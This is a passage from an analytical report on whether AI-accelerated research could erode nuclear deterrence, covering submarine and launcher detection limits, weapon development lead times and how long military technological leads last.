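| 100 km (a layer traps the sound) | 35% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

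A gain of 10 decibels would therefore matter a great deal in a long war, even if it came gradually, but less in a ten-day crisis. The bottom row is also optimistic, because many bastions are too shallow for the deep layer that SOSUS exploited. American submarines patrol an area about ten times as large, so finding them would take about ten times as long.

The defender would be searching too. If its sensors would take 30 days on average to find an intruder, and the intruder would take 60 to find the missile submarine, the intruder has a two in three chance of being found first. The defender can improve its odds by adding sensors near home, which is much easier than adding them in a rival's waters.

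### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.2 times as far. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025), an MIT thesis, examines quantum sensors, which use the behavior of atoms or superconducting circuits to measure very weak fields. The maker of one current detector claims a range of 1,200 meters. Coy estimates that the best quantum sensors could reach at most about 10 kilometers.

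That limit ignores natural magnetic noise. In one study of an airborne quantum sensor, random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained after filtering. At that level, Coy's formula gives a range of less than 3 kilometers. Even with a range of 10 kilometers, covering the whole ocean would take about a million floating detectors. Navies can also demagnetize their submarines more often or build them from less magnetic metal, as the Soviet Union did with titanium.

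### Radar and lasers in orbit

A moving submarine disturbs the water around it, and the disturbance sometimes reaches the surface. A satellite with synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image, can look for these traces at night and through cloud. American and Soviet scientists have worked on this method since the 1970s. Stefanick quotes a Chinese simulation in which the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that radar can reliably track them in the open ocean, though it might detect attack submarines that have to move fast in shallow water.

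Laser sounding, or lidar, sends pulses of light into the sea and times the reflections. It can detect a submarine that isn't moving, but only near the surface. Pimpale puts the limit at a depth of about 200 meters and reports that China is trying to reach 500. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometers a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to put three of them on a submarine 10 meters wide. That would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts. Any other object of the same size would cause a false alarm.

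A single beam also covers little water. Even if its tracks could be 100 meters apart, it would need more than five months over the patrol area to cover 10 million square kilometers once. A satellite could sweep a wider strip but would need more pulses and more power.

Clouds block the laser completely. Pimpale replies that an attacker can choose a clear day. Stefanick gives cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait as 50 to nearly 80 percent, so suppose the sky over each submarine is clear 35 percent of the time. With four submarines in separate seas, it would be clear over all of them on about 1.5 percent of days, or five days a year. With ten submarines, that would happen about once a century. Waiting for a clear day is therefore reasonable only if the rival has few submarines at sea or keeps them close together.

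### Underwater drones that follow submarines

A satellite that found a submarine might lose it again within hours, so many proposals use underwater drones to follow it. The drones' limited endurance is a serious problem. Chinese researchers estimated that a large drone with an advanced power source could travel 2,780 kilometers at about 9 kilometers an hour, which would take less than two weeks. At 19 kilometers an hour, it would last little more than a day. American missile submarines can go about twice that fast, and nuclear submarines can stay at sea for months.

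The drones could work in relays, but nobody would know in advance where the next one had to be. Stefanick assumes they can signal each other over 10 kilometers, which he considers generous, so one would have to be waiting in every 10-by-10-kilometer square. A patrol area of 10 million square kilometers would need 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and under repair. If the signals carried 30 kilometers, about 11,000 would be enough, but louder signals would be easier for the submarine to hear.

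Small nuclear reactors would solve the drones' endurance problem. Pimpale thinks engineers might develop such reactors in a year or more. Stefanick objects that a reactor would also have to be quieted, which would make the drone almost as large and expensive as an attack submarine. A submarine can also lead a drone past friendly sensors, a tactic called "delousing" in the Cold War.

### Pimpale's combined network

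Pimpale accepts that none of these methods would work alone, so he proposes combining them. Radar and laser satellites would search the oceans, drones would follow whatever the satellites found, and AI would merge the data. He thinks a state with a large enough lead in AI could build the network in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven years for a new class of submarine and would be vulnerable in between.

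He also suggests ways to make the task easier. Most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime, and a surprise attack could destroy the rest in port. The attacker might also accept missing one or two submarines if it had good missile defenses. His most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that every working reactor emits and no shield can stop. Nearly all of them pass through detectors too, so detectors have to be very large. One of today's large detectors holds 50,000 tons of water.

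Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, but that forecast depends on research continuing at roughly its usual pace. If AI made research ten times faster, 20 years' worth of research would take two years. This is probably the best argument for taking Pimpale's proposal seriously. But some of Stefanick's objections would still hold, because faster research would not change how magnetic fields weaken with distance or make clouds transparent to lasers.

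Pimpale considers mass production the biggest uncertainty. He also warns that rivals would see the network's satellites and start on countermeasures. To avoid this, he suggests secretly adding radar to communications satellites such as Starlink, though he doubts that anyone could keep such a project secret for long. These satellites can already receive faint signals, but they can't yet send powerful radar pulses. Much of the evidence on submarine detection is classified, so outsiders can't rule out that a navy already detects submarines better than the public research suggests.

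### From the Scud hunt to radar satellites

Missiles on trucks are easier to see than submarines, but they have also been hard to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles from mobile launchers, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition made roughly 1,500 air strikes on launchers and other Scud targets. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's study of the campaign, could not confirm any of these losses. The Iraqis used decoys, hid launchers under bridges and drove away within minutes of firing. Aircrews saw launches or launchers 42 times but located the target well enough to attack it only eight times. Iraq did fire fewer missiles after the first ten days, so the hunt may have forced launcher crews to spend more time hiding.

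Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that hiding has become a much less reliable way to protect nuclear weapons, because sensors are now more varied, observe for longer, record finer detail and send their data back faster. *The Standstill Conundrum* goes further and argues that new sensors and data analysis will leave states unable to guarantee a nuclear response to a first strike.

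The argument about launchers depends heavily on how often a satellite passes. Pimpale puts the current interval for radar satellites at about 30 minutes. A truck going 50 kilometers an hour can travel 25 kilometers in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,000 square kilometers. With a pass every three minutes, the circle shrinks to about 20 square kilometers. Roads and hills make the real area smaller. Winter-Levy says that public studies usually assume the attacker would cover the whole area with nuclear warheads, so an attack that is impossible over a large area could become possible over a smaller one.

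But the launcher keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. Pimpale gives a flight time of ten minutes for a submarine-launched missile fired from 2,000 kilometers away. The launcher could travel 8 kilometers in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 220 square kilometers. If it drove twice as fast, the area would be four times as large. Even constant tracking would not solve this problem unless the attacker could redirect the warhead in flight.

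Pimpale thinks launchers are the easier target, and that states could build a radar network to watch them continuously without any help from AI. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a network in 2028. He also lists countermeasures that a defender could put in place within months:

- Metal mesh over a road blocks radar in much the same way as the mesh in a microwave oven door.
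- Jammers can drown out the radar or create false images, though they give away their own position.
- Decoy trucks force the attacker to track and strike many more targets.

The attacker could then add ordinary cameras, which see through mesh in clear daylight, and the defender could cover the mesh with cloth. Lasers might detect exhaust gas leaking from the tunnel, so the defender might seal and ventilate the tunnel or switch to electric trucks. Each step costs money, and Pimpale argues that the defender would end up with expensive fixed shelters in place of launchers that could go anywhere. This may be true, but the shelters would still protect the missiles as long as the attacker didn't know which shelters held them.

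Pimpale's better argument is about peacetime, when Russia and China keep their launchers in known garrisons. An attacker who achieved complete surprise would not need to hunt for them. But if the defender noticed preparations for the attack, it could send the launchers out within hours and more submarines to sea within days.

### Why an attacker must find every weapon at once

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that much better tracking would not be enough. The attacker would have to locate every submarine, launcher and silo at the same moment. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory.

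Suppose an attacker can track each of ten submarines 95 percent of the time. If the lapses are independent, it has all ten in view only

0.95^10 ≈ 60 percent

of the time. To hold all ten 95 percent of the time, it would have to track each one about 99.5 percent of the time. If the rival also had 100 launchers on the road, and the attacker tracked each of them 99.5 percent of the time, it would have all the launchers in view only 61 percent of the time.

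The lapses might not be independent. If they all had the same cause, such as a fault in the attacker's software, the attacker would track all ten submarines 95 percent of the time and lose all ten the other 5 percent. If only three submarines were at sea and the lapses were independent, an attacker who could track each one 95 percent of the time would track all three at once 86 percent of the time. Small fleets are therefore at much greater risk, and sending more submarines to sea is an obvious response for a country that fears an attack.

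The attacker could not rehearse the strike against the real targets either. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI-generated list of the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. The president would have to be sure that the system had identified every decoy, and would not find out whether it had until after the attack had begun.

Some strategists argue that an attacker would gain a lot by destroying most of a rival's weapons, even if it missed some, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy describes this view, known as damage limitation, as long-standing US government policy, though most academics reject it. It weakens the argument that an attacker must find every weapon, but a leader would still have to choose to lose two cities, with no guarantee that the number would stay at two.

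Winter-Levy and Lalwani admit that a very fast AI takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their assessment. They think the outcome would depend on whether AI gives one state new military abilities faster than its rivals can adapt. Even then, they expect some obstacles to remain, because armed forces would have to test the new methods and plan the attack, and leaders would have to approve it.

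Winter-Levy also thinks that some advances would be much harder for rivals to notice than others. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or an ocean full of new sensors, but a state could also use AI to get more out of the data it already collects, without building new hardware. Better sonar processing, the one method Sanchez found useful, is one example. A navy that gained 10 decibels from new software could keep its old microphones, and its rivals might not realize they needed quieter submarines.

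## How long it takes to turn a discovery into a fielded force

A navy could install better sonar software within weeks, but most of the advances in the eight cases needed factories, aircraft or satellites. The table gives lead times in years from the event in the first column.

| Case and starting point | First working version | First use in war | Useful numbers | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
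| Atomic bomb, from the discovery of fission (1938) | 6.6 | 6.6 | About 10 | Building the plants |
| Chain Home radar, from the Daventry experiment (1935) | Under 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Building the stations and the network |
| Enigma codebreaking, from Rejewski's work on the rotors (1932) | Within weeks | About 7.5 | About 8.5 | Keeping up with German changes |
| Weaknesses that AI found in ciphers (2026) | None known | None known | None known | Making an attack practical |
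| F-117 stealth aircraft, from Ufimtsev's theory (1962) | 15 | 27 | 21 | Waiting for a program |
| Fiber-optic drones, from a Ukrainian prototype (2022) | 0 | 2 | 2 to 3 | Producing cheap fiber |
| Missile interceptors in orbit, from Reagan's speech (1983) | None proven after 43 | None | None | Making enough of them cheaply |
| Satellite radar that detects submarines (1970s) | None proven after about 50 | None | None | Getting a reliable signal |

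The F-117 had been in service for six years when it first saw combat, over Panama in 1989. The choice of starting point also matters most for this aircraft, since 12 of the 21 years passed before the program began. An AI system that read all of physics might have recognized the use of Ufimtsev's theory in 1963, but the US Air Force had little reason to buy such an unusual aircraft until Soviet-made missiles began shooting down its conventional ones.

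Chain Home and the fiber-optic drones reached useful numbers soonest, mainly because existing industries could make most of the parts. The bomb took about twice as long as Chain Home because it needed materials that nobody had produced in quantity. These are all famous cases, though, so they are a poor guide to the ordinary weapons program.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the Pentagon wanted to know whether its spending on research had paid off. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, two sea mines and a night-vision scope. They compared each one with its predecessor to find ideas that the older design had not used, then traced each idea back to the people who first had it and tested it. The teams spent about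 three months on each system and documented 710 of these "events", none from before 1945.

No single contribution explained much of the improvement in any weapon, and a typical system depended on 100 or more new ones. In *Project Hindsight*, an earlier summary for *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 10 percent of the innovations existed when engineers designed the previous system, 10 to 20 years before. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon in development. Some curiosity-driven research took 20 years or more.

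This finding was unwelcome to people who funded curiosity-driven research. The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) responded with histories of five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemical technique). It traced them back as far as possible, in some cases to the 1850s. About 70 percent of the events it identified were research with no practical aim, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

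The two studies disagree largely because they counted different things. Hindsight counted only the advances since 1945 that made a new weapon better than its predecessor. Newton's mechanics would not appear in such a comparison, because the old missile depended on it as much as the new one. TRACES chose products that were new in kind, so there was no earlier version whose science it could exclude. Each result also suited the study's sponsor. The Pentagon, which buys weapons, sponsored Hindsight, and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, sponsored TRACES.

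Another weakness of Hindsight's count is that it gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better way to make a component. The Pentagon conceded in its own report that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor.

An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Special Issue on ISTAS 2018* (2019) defends the 20-year limit. It points out that Hindsight was already finding fewer events as it looked back beyond five years before a weapon's development began, so a longer search might have added little. That may be right, but the teams relied on old files and people's memories, which would also make early work harder to find.

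About 41 percent of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60 percent of those behind Minuteman II, came after engineering development had started. The Pentagon had begun work on Lance and two other systems after being assured that the necessary knowledge existed, but in all three cases it did not. AI could therefore save time late in a program as well as at the start, by helping engineers with problems they had assumed were solved.

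If a weapon depends on a hundred small advances, a state whose AI worked in every field at once could produce them together, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. But if 95 of them arrive in a year and the other five need long experiments, the state has to delay the weapon or build it without those five.

### GAO's figures for 2026

Hindsight and TRACES looked mainly at where ideas came from. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) later followed four army weapons, including the Abrams tank and the Javelin missile, from concept to full production. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the best source for a larger and more recent sample.

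GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programs. The 43 that have delivered a first capability took an average of 132 months (11 years) from the start of the program. Another 17 have target dates that average 149 months (12.4 years) from the start. GAO puts the portfolio average at just over 12 years, although weighting these two groups by size gives 11.4. A first capability means only that some units have the weapon and can operate it, so fielding it in useful numbers takes longer.

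GAO expects the average to rise. The average leaves out six programs that are so late they are setting new dates. Eight others have postponed tests or production decisions but kept their old delivery dates. The figures also exclude classified programs, some of which may be faster.

The causes of delay include immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. GAO also blames the Pentagon's habit of fixing a weapon's requirements years in advance and then working through the stages one by one, which risks delivering something obsolete. A fast track is supposed to produce a prototype or a fielded system within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with several technologies that nobody had yet shown to work in realistic conditions.

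The program to put new commercial engines on the B-52, a bomber from the early Cold War, began on the fast track but is now expected to take 14 years to deliver a first capability. The F-15EX, an updated version of a 1970s fighter, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

AI could probably help with immature technology and bad software. It would help less with requirements, because generals and officials have to agree on what they want, and they can still change their minds even if AI speeds up the design work.

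### The U-2, Atlas and Polaris

American programs were once much faster. According to Project Hindsight, the Hound Dog missile took about three years to develop, the C-141 transport aircraft three and a half years from contract to first service, and the Mark 46 torpedo about five years from the start of development to delivery. These systems contained far less software than modern ones.

| Program | Start | First success | Ready or in use | Total time |
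|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 spy plane | Approval, November 1954 | First flight, August 1955 | First flight over the Soviet Union, July 1956 | 19 months |
| Atlas, the first American ICBM | Top priority, 1954 | First successful flight, December 1957 | First missiles on alert, late 1959 | About 5 years |
| Polaris A-1, a submarine-launched missile | Main technical decisions, April 1957 | First launch from under water, July 1960 | First patrol, November 1960 | About 3.5 years |

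President Eisenhower personally approved the U-2, and the CIA bought it outside the normal purchasing system. Lockheed only needed to get a camera very high, and it could use an existing type of engine. The CIA also accepted risks that a peacetime air force might not. Crashes killed three U-2 pilots in 1956, and the flights continued.

The Air Force did many parts of the Atlas program at the same time. It hired a second company to build another missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed, and began work on launch sites before Atlas had flown successfully. The first two test missiles went out of control in 1957, but the program continued and the third one worked. The five-year figure leaves out earlier work. The Air Force had given Convair a contract to work on the missile in 1951, but the project became urgent only when hydrogen bombs promised a much lighter warhead.

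The Navy fielded Polaris quickly partly by using little new science. Project Hindsight found "surprisingly little really new technology" in the A-1. The launch tubes came mainly from pre-1945 torpedo technology, and part of the missile's shock protection system came from the gear that stops aircraft on a carrier's deck. To save time, the Navy cut open a submarine already under construction and added a section for the missiles. Polaris was at sea five years ahead of its original target. The later A-3 version used much more new technology.

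The U-2 and Polaris were developed quickly because their designers used what already existed. This is a problem for the argument about AI, because a surprise that came from decades of accelerated science would require many new things to work together. High priority did not guarantee success either. The Air Force cancelled its Navaho cruise missile in 1957 after about eleven years of work, by which time ballistic missiles had overtaken it.

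### What AI could shorten at each stage

In an article for the Modern War Institute, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle argues that skilled human thinking is now the scarcest resource at every step from battlefield observation to fielded weapon. He argues that if AI made such thinking plentiful, laboratories, factories and test ranges would become the scarce resources.

AI would save the most time in design. In November 2025 the Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two after years of trouble with an unstable design. GAO had earlier advised the Navy to check whether the design was complete before starting the second ship. AI could draw and cross-check thousands of compartments, pipes and cables before construction began, though the Navy could still ask for changes afterward.

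Prototypes depend more on workshops. AI can plan the tooling and, as the Hudson Institute suggests, find alternative suppliers before a shortage stops work, but somebody still has to cast, machine and join the parts. Lockheed's stealth prototype first flew 20 months after the contract, and its much simpler U-2 first flew eight months after approval.

Testing has a limit that comes from statistics. Suppose an air force wants 95 percent confidence that a missile works at least 95 percent of the time. If every test succeeds, the number of tests *n* has to satisfy

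0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* = 59. At one flight a month, that is almost five years. An air force content with 90 percent reliability would need 29 flights. Cleverer analysis cannot make 10 flights as informative as 59, unless engineers have other evidence that they trust, such as ground tests of the parts or a well-proven simulation. In practice armed forces often accept fewer tests and more doubt.

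In production, AI could schedule work, spot defects and redesign parts to make them easier to build. The remaining time goes to putting up buildings, installing machines, hiring workers and waiting for suppliers to expand their own factories. A single missing part can hold up everything else, as the barrier for separating uranium did at Oak Ridge.

Training and doctrine are easy to overlook because they produce no visible equipment. British codebreakers were reading German air force messages regularly about a year before commanders could make good use of them. Before the first weapon arrives, AI could train crews in simulators and suggest tactics by simulating thousands of battles. Crews would then have to try those tactics with real equipment, in bad weather, alongside units that have never seen the weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the US military can transform itself with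 AI in the near future, especially where AI has to control physical machines.

### An invented 18-year program

Suppose a country wants a stealthy drone that can search for mobile missile launchers deep inside a rival's territory. Without AI, going from the first research to several trained squadrons would take 18 years. The division into stages is invented, but the total is realistic for a program that takes about as long as the average GAO reports, with some research before it and a build-up of squadrons after it.

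| Stage | Years without AI | With modest AI help | With strong AI help | With strong AI and capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Design and software | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prototype | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Testing and repair of faults | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Production | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Training and doctrine | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **14** | **8** | **5** |

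With modest help, AI speeds up research and design by about a third and helps a little with the other stages. The program then finishes four years early, which a rival might not notice among the usual delays. With strong help, AI does nearly all the research, design and programming and also plans the tests. The program then takes eight years, a little less than half the original time, and seven of those years go to building, testing, producing and training.

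Fielding the drone in eight years instead of 18 would be a serious advantage if only one side could do it. It would still fall far short of a tenfold speed-up, which would mean fielding it in 1.8 years. Even in the last column, testing and training alone take longer than that.

Overlapping the stages would save time, as it did with Atlas. If the country built the factory during the tests, it could save up to two of the eight years. The usual risk is that a late test reveals a fault in aircraft that are already finished. AI makes this risk more acceptable because it could redesign the faulty part in days, though workers would still have to take the finished aircraft apart.

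### Robots, simulation and software

People who expect rapid acceleration can reply that the table is based too heavily on today's industry. Robots could build the factories as well as the weapons, simulations could replace most test flights, and some of the most dangerous capabilities are software, which needs no production line.

The reply about robots is right in principle, and the last column of the table already allows for it, but somebody has to build the robots first. If a country had 10,000 capable robots and doubled the number every year, it would take almost seven years to reach a million. If the number doubled every three months, it would take about 20 months. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because no robot industry has yet grown this way. Lavelle, writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks general-purpose robots are still clumsy at many of the tasks that military hardware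 requires. Robots also need motors, magnets and chips, so their factories would depend on mines and suppliers that may be slower to expand.

The Hudson Institute argues that simulation can replace months of physical testing. That is plausible for familiar designs, but the Pentagon has barely begun to build the tools. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a weapon that engineers update with data from the real one. GAO found that only four of 48 programs were developing or planning a complete digital twin that met its standards. Simulation is also weakest at predicting the enemy's behavior. Excalibur shells, for example, had passed their tests long before Russian jamming made most of them miss in Ukraine.

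The reply about software is the most convincing of the three. An attack on a cipher, a jamming program or a better way to process sonar recordings can go into service as soon as it works and the equipment can run it. Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones showed how quickly this can happen.

Software can also take longer to deliver than a ship. In late 2025, the US Air Force's acquisition chief recommended that the Pentagon cancel OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. AI could now write much of that code in a fraction of the time. But GAO found in 2019 that the program was not acting on user feedback, which led to a growing list of problems. Faster coding would have helped only if the programmers had been told which problems to fix.

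### Planning for faster science

Long lead times also expose a country to other people's discoveries. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that defense planning has relied on countries developing defenses about as quickly as science creates new ways to defeat them. They expect AI to speed up the science so that defense development falls behind. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

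An analyst extrapolating from past progress in about 2010 or 2015 would have expected three recent AI advances to come much later. At the old rate of improvement, biologists would not have predicted the shapes of proteins as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. Another AI system made weather simulations 45,000 times faster, or about 15 and a half doublings. With computing speed doubling every 18 months, hardware alone would not have achieved that until 2045. A third system predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, so finding that many would have taken them 160 years.

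All three examples are advances in calculation. They are good evidence that some sciences can progress faster than expected, but they give little reason to expect that weapons will too.

The argument is still persuasive, because an attacker does not need to match the defender's whole force. Exploiting one weakness may be enough if the defender cannot repair it for ten years. Generous and colleagues also point out that searching for weaknesses has become cheap. In their example, a small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars. When answers are easy to check, the agents can be useful even if they are wrong almost every time.

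They doubt that the United States could modify its present nuclear forces fast enough to stay ahead of such discoveries. They would instead prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that one discovery could not defeat them all. These would include some that the country developed but chose not to deploy. They admit that this might start an arms race.

Lavelle proposes to shorten the first clock by starting early on the things that take longest to build. He wants factories that can switch designs quickly, more test ranges and laboratories, and satellite links that carry data from every unit back to the engineers. To keep the factories busy, the Pentagon would steadily buy cheap, short-lived weapons, paying for them partly with money it now spends maintaining old ones.

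In the invented program, a suitable existing factory might cut production from two years to one, so the strong-AI version would take seven years instead of eight. The gain would be much larger for a small drone or a missile, where production is most of the work, and close to zero for a submarine, because no flexible factory can switch from making drones to welding a pressure hull.

Buying short-lived weapons also makes sense as insurance against faster science. If science moved ten times faster, a drone that lasts five years would face 50 years of progress at today's pace, and a submarine that lasts 42 years would face 420. But cheap, short-lived equipment may be worse when a war starts, and the country has to keep buying it whether or not science speeds up.

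Spare capacity would be just as useful to a country that was behind in AI. Ukraine had an earlier prototype of the fiber-optic drone, but Russia's production mattered more. If AI makes good designs plentiful and easy to steal, the country with the most adaptable factories may field them first, even if its rival has better AI.

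## How long a technological lead lasts

A country that fields a new weapon first has an advantage until its rivals copy or counter it. In the cases in the table, that took from a few days to more than thirty years. The table leaves out missile interceptors in orbit, which have not yet given any country a lead.

| Lead | Window of advantage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | 4 years to the first Soviet test | Copy, with help from spies |
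| German navigation beams, 1940–41 | Zero to 2 months | Jamming |
| British airborne radar with searchlights, 1942 | 3 to 6 months | Warning receiver |
| Centimeter-wave airborne radar, 1943 | 5 months | New tactics, then a receiver |
| Foil over Hamburg, 1943 | 1 month | New tactics |
| German SN-2 night-fighter radar, 1944 | About 6 months | Capture of a set, then longer foil |
| Reading Enigma, from 1940 | The rest of the war, with gaps | Nothing in wartime; disclosure in 1973–74 |
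| American tracking of Soviet submarines, from the 1960s | About 20 years | Quieter submarines |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | About 16 years | Rediscovery and publication |
| F-117 stealth aircraft, 1983 | 16 years to the first loss, 34 to a Chinese stealth fighter | Tactics, then a rival aircraft |
| Excalibur shells in Ukraine, 2023 | Several months at most | Jamming |
| Russian fiber-optic drones, 2024 | A week to the first copy, probably a year or more to copies in useful numbers | Copy |
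| AI's findings about ciphers, 2026 | None known | Disclosure by the companies |

Six of these leads ended within about six months because the other side found a countermeasure or changed its tactics. The leads that lasted for decades depended on secrets that left no trace, or on machines so complex that a rival had to rebuild part of its own forces to respond.

How often a weapon is used in combat explains some of the difference. Crews who fight every night soon notice that something has changed, but the F-117 saw less than two months of major combat in the sixteen years before its first loss. A rarely used weapon can keep a lead in peacetime that it might lose within weeks in a long war.

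### Why counters usually come before copies

A countermeasure only has to disrupt one thing a technology depends on, while a copy has to do everything the original does. To protect its U-boats from British radar, Germany needed only a receiver that could pick up the radar's pulses, and later an order to stay under water, rather than a radar as good as Britain's. The German navy gave that order before it understood which radar was finding its boats, so a countermeasure can work even when the defender has the wrong explanation.

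A weapon may still be worth having after the enemy has countered it, because countermeasures take time and labor. U-boats lost hunting time by staying submerged, and Ukrainian soldiers who put up nets to protect a highway from drones are unavailable for other work.

Unpredictability is one of the easiest countermeasures to adopt. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania research center Perry World House, argues that opponents in war learn to mix their choices so that no single enemy strategy is sure to win, and that even a perfect intelligence can therefore lose. If a commander rolls a die to choose among six roads, a superintelligence that cannot see the die has a one-in-six chance of guessing the right road.

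In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND produced with Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state without AGI would have many ways to respond to a rival that had it. If the rival had a nearly perfect missile defense, for instance, a nuclear state could smuggle small bombs into the rival's country or send them toward its ports in underwater vehicles. These responses would be cheap compared with building a missile defense, but extremely dangerous for everyone.

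The atomic bomb and American tracking of Soviet submarines are the main exceptions among the cases, because the Soviet Union could end those leads only by building its own bombs and quieter submarines.

### HMS Dreadnought and multiple-warhead missiles

Two other famous leads ended when a rival copied the technology, and in both cases the copy caused trouble for the leader. HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first equivalent, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, so Britain's lead lasted a little under three years. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal to move its new ships between the Baltic and the North Sea, and did not finish the work until 1914.

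HMS Dreadnought made older battleships much less valuable, and Britain had more of those than anyone else. But other navies were already considering similar ships, so if Britain had waited, another navy might have built one first. German designers also knew how to build dreadnoughts, and Britain stayed ahead of Germany until 1914 because it built more of them.

In 1970 the United States fielded the first missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs. The Soviet Union followed about five years later. Its missiles were larger, so it could eventually put ten warheads on an SS-18, while the American Minuteman III carried three. By the early 1980s the 308 SS-18s could carry about 3,080 warheads, nearly three for every American missile silo. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser in 1970, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about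 what would happen once both sides had MIRVs.

### Horowitz on who can follow

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes a theory of why some countries copy a military innovation quickly and others never do. His adoption-capacity theory considers the innovation's financial cost and how much an armed force has to change its organization to adopt it. The financial cost is lower if companies already sell the underlying technology. Organizational change includes changes to the force's training, career paths and idea of its purpose.

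An innovation that is expensive but needs little reorganization spreads among rich countries and tends to favor those that are already strongest. Newcomers can gain an advantage from a cheap innovation that needs a lot of reorganization, because old and successful organizations often resist change the most. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganization. Britain pioneered them, the United States and Japan made the best use of them in the Second World War, and most navies never operated a large one. Countries that can't adopt an innovation can, for example, join an ally that has it or look for a countermeasure, as the Soviet Union did when it built submarines and missiles to sink American carriers.

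AI would probably lower the financial barrier most for weapons whose cost is mainly design and software. A jamming program designed by AI would cost a follower almost nothing to copy, and most armies could use it without reorganizing. A constellation of interceptors would remain too expensive for all but a few countries. Other weapons, such as large drone swarms, fall in between. Many countries could afford them, but an army might have to give up some of its tanks, pilots and command posts to adopt them.

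Organizational change may become the harder barrier if AI produces a new design every few months, because crews would have to keep learning new equipment. Complexity can also stop a rich and willing follower from catching up, as Gilli and Gilli argue about stealth aircraft. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz agrees that the equivalent of 10,000 tireless Einsteins would produce many breakthroughs, but says the military value of AGI depends on the timeframe and the use.

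### A leader one year ahead

Suppose AI makes research ten times faster in two rival countries, and the follower makes every discovery one year after the leader. Both need five years to field what they discover, which is fast by current American standards. If the leader makes a discovery in January 2030, it fields the resulting weapon in January 2035, and the follower fields its version in January 2036.

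The leader's window is one year. During that year it gains the results of another ten research-years, so by 2036 it is fielding something better. The leader's newest forces are always ten research-years ahead of the follower's newest forces, yet the follower matches each generation one calendar year after it appears. In general,

window = follower's delay in discovery + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

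This formula does not include the speed of research. If both countries speed up their research equally and the follower stays one year behind, the gap between their weapons grows, but the window does not get longer.

| What changes | Follower's delay in discovery | Leader's fielding time | Follower's fielding time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Leader fields faster | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 4 years |
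| Both field faster | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Follower's research is only 5 times faster than normal | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Follower's research is only twice as fast as normal | 13 years | 5 years | 5 years | 13 years |
| Follower learns of the weapon only when the leader uses it | 5.5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 5.5 years |
| The same, but the follower has faster factories | 5.5 years | 5 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |

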